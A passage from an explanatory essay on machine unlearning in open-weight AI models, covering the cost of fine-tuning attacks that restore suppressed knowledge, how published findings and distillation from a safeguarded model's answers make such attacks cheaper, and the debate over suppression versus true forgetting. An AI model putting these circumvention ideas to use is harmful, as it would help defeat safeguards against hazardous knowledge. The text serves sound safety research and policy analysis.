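When weights are downloadable, the developer can neither filter requests nor recall copies, so the cost of an attack has to provide nearly all the protection. The 2026 safety report acknowledges "fundamental limitations" to how thoroughly developers can safeguard such models. The attacker also pays only once. If someone posted the weights produced by the $400 attack on the reference model and 1,000 people downloaded them, the attack would have cost 40 cents per person. The added cost would then protect only against people who cannot find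 the restored copy.

Attackers can also choose another model. If an equally capable open model still has the knowledge, unlearning it in one model doesn't make the attacker's easiest route any harder. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months. Suppressing knowledge in a company's own model may therefore offer protection only until a similarly capable open model appears without the same treatment. The Singapore Consensus concludes that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning.

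According to the 2026 safety report, data curation helps open-weight models resist harmful fine-tuning, but a developer has to get it right in advance. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that developers may discover a curation failure only at the end of a long training run, and may have to start again to fix it.

### Why a published cost can fall

The cost C(τ) is the minimum over known attacks, so a new attack can lower it but cannot raise it. In the example, if someone finds a way to restore the unlearned model in 12 minutes, the cost drops from $4 to $0.40 and the relative cost from 1% to 0.1%, although the weights have not changed. Qi and colleagues weakened TAR's claims of resistance in this way by changing the learning rate schedule.

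The cost of an attack falls partly because attackers can reuse published findings. An attacker who must try ten settings at two hours each spends 20 hours, or $40. Once a paper reports the right setting, other attackers spend only $4. Cheaper processors lower the cost further, and other AI models may too. *Gradient Sealing* cites a 2026 finding that a safeguarded model's answers can be used as training data to elicit harmful capabilities, which would save an attacker some of the work of collecting text.

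A published attack cost is an upper estimate of what the cheapest attack requires, and it goes out of date when someone finds a cheaper one. A company that serves its model through an interface can respond by training a replacement model, but weights that people have already downloaded remain vulnerable to the cheaper attack.

### A correction or a weaker goal?

Several researchers think the field was right to move away from removal. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance and expect no great technical improvement soon. They think output suppression is often what people actually want. They urge judges and regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable best efforts, and to judge effectiveness by "how difficult it would be to extract the suppressed information". The European Union's highest court accepted something similar in a 2019 case about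 the right to be forgotten. It asked Google for measures that prevent users in the EU from reaching certain search results or "at the very least, seriously discourage" them, without requiring it to delete the underlying data. Barez and colleagues observe that the law treats deletion as all or nothing, while the available techniques can only offer degrees of assurance.

Other researchers think the field has settled for a weaker goal while still calling it unlearning. Shankar and colleagues argue that true forgetting is the minimum defence against hazardous knowledge and deliberately planted backdoors, and they call the gap between it and existing methods the central security problem. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), which concerns image generators, sets a stricter standard. It argues that where the training data included child sexual abuse material,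 a probabilistic assurance is not acceptable, and developers need exact unlearning, which guarantees that the images have no effect on the model's output. Bogen and colleagues partly agree. They accept suppression as a goal but object to calling it unlearning, and they agree that removal may be necessary, though not sufficient, for illegal content.

The view that making knowledge harder to recover is a weaker goal than removing it is most persuasive when the data itself is harmful, as with abuse images, or when the attacker could not get the information elsewhere. It is less persuasive for published science. A model that met Shankar and colleagues' definition of true forgetting could still learn virology from published texts, much as Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models quickly caught up on medicine.

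Their ranking of needs looks questionable for the same reason. They ask for true forgetting of hazardous knowledge but accept a weakened internal representation for memorised personal details. An attacker can find the contents of a deleted textbook elsewhere but not those of a deleted medical record, and one successful extraction permanently exposes the record.
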